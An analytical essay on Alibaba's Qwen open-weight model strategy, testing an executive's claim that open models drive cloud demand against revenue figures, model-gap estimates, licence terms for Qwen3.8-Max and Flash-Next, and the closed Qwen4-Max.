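Customer numbers from the summer of 2024 seem at first to show that open models increase demand for cloud services. On 5 July, Zhou told the World AI Conference that downloads of open Qwen models had doubled in two months to more than 20 million. He also said that business customers of Bailian, the paid platform, had risen from 90,000 to 230,000 over the same period. Zhou mentioned the two increases together, and Longport concluded that Alibaba was using open models to steer customers to its cloud.

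On 21 May, however, Alibaba had cut the prices of its Qwen models by up to 97 per cent, and Zhou said that many customers had begun to use models directly on Alibaba Cloud after the cut. In the same period, Alibaba also released Qwen2 and upgraded Bailian, which also offered Meta's open model, Llama, and Zhipu's ChatGLM. New customers could have come for any of these reasons, and the low price is the most obvious one. The businesses Zhou counted were also calling models through a paid service, so they didn't need the weights. Some may have tried a free copy first, as Lin's argument would predict, but the totals don't show how many.

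More customers did not necessarily mean more revenue, either. At a 97 per cent discount, Alibaba has to sell about 33 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. The number of customers grew about 2.6-fold, so each would have had to use roughly 13 times as many tokens as before, on average. Alibaba may have been willing to lose money for a while to build up the market, but in that case the discount, rather than the free weights, served as the cheap complement.

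### What Alibaba's revenue can show

Alibaba's cloud business has grown quickly since then. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, revenue from AI cloud and compute services rose 53 per cent from a year earlier to 60.97 billion yuan, according to 信報財經新聞's report on the company's results, *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan of this, and their revenue more than doubled from a year earlier for the 13th quarter in a row. They must therefore have contributed at least about 9 billion yuan of the roughly 21 billion yuan increase, or at least two-fifths. Revenue from external customers rose 64 per cent, up from 45 per cent in the previous quarter. 东方财富网's *阿里云：单季收入突破600亿元，AI收入连续13个季度三位数增长* (2026) called that the fastest rate in almost six years.

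These figures support one step of the argument, that companies using more AI buy more computing and Alibaba sells them a lot of it. They don't show how much of the demand comes from open weights. One customer might rent servers to run a downloaded copy of Qwen, another might call a closed Qwen model through Bailian, a third might use DeepSeek on Alibaba Cloud, and a fourth, like Aishi, might train its own model. All four would probably add to Alibaba's AI revenue, but only the first clearly needs Qwen's weights to be open.

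Alibaba's explanation of its cloud growth doesn't separate the effect of open models from other causes. The company attributed the rise in external revenue largely to "the increasing adoption of AI-related products", as Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reported, and named industries from car making to biotechnology as sources of demand. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, pointed to new chips, cloud infrastructure, models and agents in a statement that 程 quoted in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026).

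The timing does not show whether open models increased demand, because AI revenue would most likely have risen sharply in autumn 2023 even without Qwen-7B. The 13-quarter run began in July to September 2023, when Alibaba released Qwen-7B, its first open Qwen model, which seems to support Zhou's argument. But Alibaba had already launched Qwen in April, before it released any weights, and in August the Chinese government allowed companies to offer generative AI services to the public for the first time. Growth was also measured against the same quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT, when sales of such products were probably small.

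KrASIA wrote in September 2025 that Alibaba's open releases had "already translated into revenue", but its evidence was again the growth of the whole cloud business and of its AI products. It also noted that use of models made up only a small share of what companies consumed on the cloud. Daily calls to models on Bailian had risen 15-fold in a year, but like the revenue figures, this count is weak evidence for the effect of open releases unless it separates open models from closed ones and Qwen from its rivals.

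Other cloud companies are growing too. Tencent's cloud revenue rose 35 per cent in the September 2026 quarter because of demand for AI, Global Times reported. Alibaba grew faster. Its open models may be part of the reason, but its larger range of services or its heavy spending on data centres may also explain the difference. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.48 billion yuan in the quarter, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Zhou had told LatePost in 2025 that demand for Alibaba's model services was growing faster than supply. Without spare capacity, a cloud company cannot gain many sales from a popular free model until it installs more servers, and customers who don't want to wait may go elsewhere.

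Comparing the cost of Qwen with the cloud business's profits has also become harder. In the June 2026 quarter, Alibaba combined its cloud and chip businesses in one reporting segment and put its AI model lab in another with its consumer and office apps, according to its results announcement for that quarter, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). The cloud segment earned an operating margin of 14.5 per cent in September, by Alibaba's adjusted measure, but that figure probably leaves out much of the cost of developing the models. To test Zhou's argument properly, an outsider would need to know how much rented computing runs downloaded Qwen weights, how many of the customers renting it would have come to Alibaba anyway, and how much it costs to keep making new models for them.

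## The argument that staying closed is riskier, and Alibaba's closed and paid models

In April 2025, LatePost asked Zhou what would happen if open release went badly and Alibaba lost the chance to sell closed models. He answered that "not open-sourcing actually carries greater risk" (Pandaily's translation), because open technology will at least catch up with closed technology and often develops faster. He gave Android and Spark as examples.

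Zhou didn't explain the risk, but his premises suggest a possible one. Suppose Alibaba keeps a model closed and a rival releases an equally good open model. Customers can then get the same quality from any company that hosts the rival's model, so Alibaba can no longer charge extra for its own. Meanwhile, developers learn to build on the rival's model. How serious the risk is depends on how soon the rival's model arrives and how much Alibaba can earn before then.

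Earlier in the interview, LatePost quoted a less flattering explanation of why companies open their models, from Harry Shum, a former Microsoft colleague of Zhou's: "The first place is always closed-source, the second place opens source." A leader can charge for something nobody else has, while a runner-up has less to sell and gains more from attracting users. Zhou neither accepted nor rejected this, but said that open source had many successes and then gave his reasons for releasing Qwen. Shum's remark is about companies' motives and Zhou's is about how technology develops, so both could be right. But if Shum is right, Alibaba should want to close its models once it gets ahead.

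### Android and Spark

Android is the better of Zhou's examples. Google published the code, phone makers built on it, and it became the most widely used phone operating system in the world. But Apple kept the iPhone's operating system closed and still built one of the most profitable businesses in the industry, so an open product can become more widely used than a closed one without ruining the closed one's owner. Google also keeps its app store and main apps closed, and makes money from them and from search.

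Spark is a poor example of open technology catching up with closed technology, because it largely replaced Hadoop MapReduce, another open-source system for processing large amounts of data. Outside programmers could also improve Spark and Android directly, but they cannot do that with the next Qwen model.

*开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周一笑, 2026), an analysis of open-model licences, attributes the tighter licences that the open software companies MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all adopted since 2018 to cloud companies hosting their products for free. LatePost had asked Zhou about lost business, and these companies lost some revenue to other firms even though their software did well.

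### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He counted back from the release of each major open model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and had grown by a day every day since because no better open model had appeared.

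The gap has not steadily narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind than he calculated.

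Other estimates of the gap are slightly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculated 4.4 months from its own analysis of the length of task that models can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models were therefore ahead by 0.8 of a doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5), and open models were gaining about 0.075 of a doubling a month. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held, but Raschka's uneven series is a reason to doubt that the rates will hold.

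The result also depends on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned against judging every generation of models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. They still thought that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Open models have therefore stayed close behind closed ones but have not caught up, although Zhou said they would. For a company at the front, a lead of three months can be enough. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5.1 for two months by the time an open model matched it, and soon had a better model to sell. Alibaba has no such lead over the best open models, so Zhou's warning applies to it much more than to Anthropic, roughly as one would expect from Shum's remark.

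Open models keep up with closed ones only because a few companies pay to train them and choose to publish the weights. The gap would grow if those companies stopped, although Zhou presented catching up as one of the "laws of technological development".

### The flagships Alibaba kept closed

While Zhou ran Qwen, Alibaba did not release the weights of its Max models. It launched Qwen2.5-Max around the Spring Festival in January 2025, three months before his interview appeared, and Qwen3-Max that September. In May 2026, shortly before Zhou changed roles, it introduced Qwen3.7-Max, which Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference* described as proprietary. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. In the model card, the technical description published with the weights, the Qwen team said it was bringing a Max-class model to open release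 "for the first time".

Only one Max model before Qwen4-Max was open, but some press coverage gives a different impression. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts that model in its summary with "earlier Qwen flagships", as though those had all been open. The contrast makes more sense if "flagship" means the largest open model of a generation, as it did when Pandaily used the word for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

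These closed models are hard to reconcile with Zhou's claim if he meant it to apply to every model. Flagships compete most directly with the best open models, so if staying closed is the greater risk, Alibaba should have opened its flagships first. Zhou's words could also mean only that a company takes a greater risk by having no good open models at all, which fits what Alibaba did under him. But that narrower claim doesn't settle which models a company should release, and LatePost's question about lost sales matters most for the best ones.

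### What the Qwen3.8-Max licence restricts

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Four days later, TechNode reported in *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) that the company planned to take a share of the revenue large commercial users earned from the model. Alibaba had not yet settled the percentage. Until then, companies had generally paid nothing to run most of its open models in their own data centres.

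The licence requires a company to reach a separate agreement with Alibaba if it offers model as a service (MaaS) or an "AI Work Assistant" and its revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. An "AI Work Assistant" is mainly a product for coding or office work. 周一笑 noted that the licence gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples and leaves out specialised products such as translation tools. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) also reported.

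Reports differ on which revenue counts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the threshold as if it applied to the revenue of the service or assistant built on the model. 周一笑 says it covers the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, and eWeek likewise refers to aggregate revenue. This second reading has better support, and under it Amazon would need Alibaba's agreement before earning any revenue from hosting Qwen3.8-Max.

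Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 uses the same approach, but its threshold is lower and applies to a narrower range of businesses. Alibaba's 2023 terms for Qwen-7B depended on the number of users instead, according to Newswit's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Its 7-Billion-Parameter LLM Models*.

| Model | Commercial users that need a separate licence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B (August 2023) | Any | 100 million monthly active users |
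| Kimi K3 (2026) | Companies selling access to models | Over $20 million in total revenue in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Companies selling access to models or AI work assistants | Over $50 million in total revenue in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | None (Apache 2.0) | None |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | Companies selling access to models or AI work assistants | None; permission needed at any size |

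Under the 2023 terms, a hosting company with 10,000 business customers and $60 million in revenue could have sold access to Qwen-7B without Alibaba's agreement, because it had far too few users to reach the threshold. It would need Alibaba's agreement to sell access to Qwen3.8-Max. If its revenue were $30 million, it would need Moonshot's agreement for Kimi K3 but not Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-Max. A bank with billions in revenue could use either model for its own staff without asking permission.

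The new terms therefore address the main weakness in the cloud argument, which is that rivals can sell computing for Qwen without sharing the revenue. They affect few companies so far. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to 周一笑, who concluded that within China the thresholds bind only the big cloud platforms, such as ByteDance's and Baidu's. Moonshot was asking for as much as 30 per cent of revenue in some negotiations, but neither it nor Alibaba had yet reported significant income from its licence.

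Alibaba also left features out of the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, which handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The Qwen team said the paid version adds image input, direct answers, built-in tools and a longer default limit on input. The model's size also makes it hard to run. At 16 bits per parameter, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 4,800 gigabytes, enough to fill 60 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even at 4 bits, they would fill 15. Most companies that want to use the model will have to go through a hosting service, and large hosting services need a deal with Alibaba.

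Flash-Next departs further from Alibaba's earlier terms because it is not a flagship. It has 125 billion parameters, uses 6 billion at a time, and previewed the next generation's design. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, argued that its licence mattered more than its design under the European Union's AI Act, which relaxes some duties only for models with a free and open licence.

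### Qwen4-Max and the case for a split

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed. The announcement neither mentioned releasing them nor explained why they were withheld, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba promised to open other models in the series, which TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* described as small and medium-sized.

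There is only weak evidence that Qwen4-Max had a technical lead that would explain Alibaba's decision to close it. The model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, Stan reported. Moonshot had released the weights of the Pro version of K3.1 twelve days earlier. Alibaba also did not use the closure to raise prices. It charged overseas developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. However, closing the model does stop other hosts from offering it for less.

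One way to read this is that smaller open models attract developers and the closed flagship brings in money. Alibaba has followed this pattern since at least January 2025, with one exception before Qwen4-Max returned to it. eWeek similarly saw the free 27-billion-parameter model as a way to draw in customers who would later need the Max model. But it went too far in suggesting that any business that grows large enough ends up paying, since the licence exempts internal use and many kinds of application.

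Alibaba may instead be retreating from Zhou's original case. The licences are better evidence of this than the closed flagships. Alibaba began with a limit on large users in 2023, moved many models to the unrestricted Apache licence as it tried to build a following, and then brought back limits in 2026. With Flash-Next, even a start-up selling access to the model has to ask permission first, which undercuts Zhou's promise that companies could experiment "without hesitation". The new limits affect researchers and companies that use Qwen internally much less.

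The first reading is more convincing for the flagships, because Alibaba had never regularly opened them. Alibaba has clearly pulled back in the hosting business, though. Neither change shows that Zhou changed his mind, since Alibaba made these decisions after he stopped running Qwen in June.

Some rivals have found other ways to make money. On 13 August, DeepSeek released new weights for its V4-Pro model under the permissive MIT licence and announced that its own peak price for output would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Zhipu, which also uses the MIT licence for its newest flagships, raised prices by 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its paid service still grew by 400 per cent, according to 周一笑. Zhipu's results are good evidence for Zhou's view that customers will pay for a service even when they can download the model for free.

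### Misuse of released weights

Zhou's comparison of risks leaves out the harm someone could do with a released model, which its owner can no longer withdraw. He did not raise the subject in the LatePost interview or in his statement on the release of Qwen-7B, though he may have discussed it elsewhere. Alibaba announced safety measures with Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, it kept training data on defensive computer security but removed data meant to make the model better at attacks, and it added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba did not link these measures to its decision to keep the weights closed.
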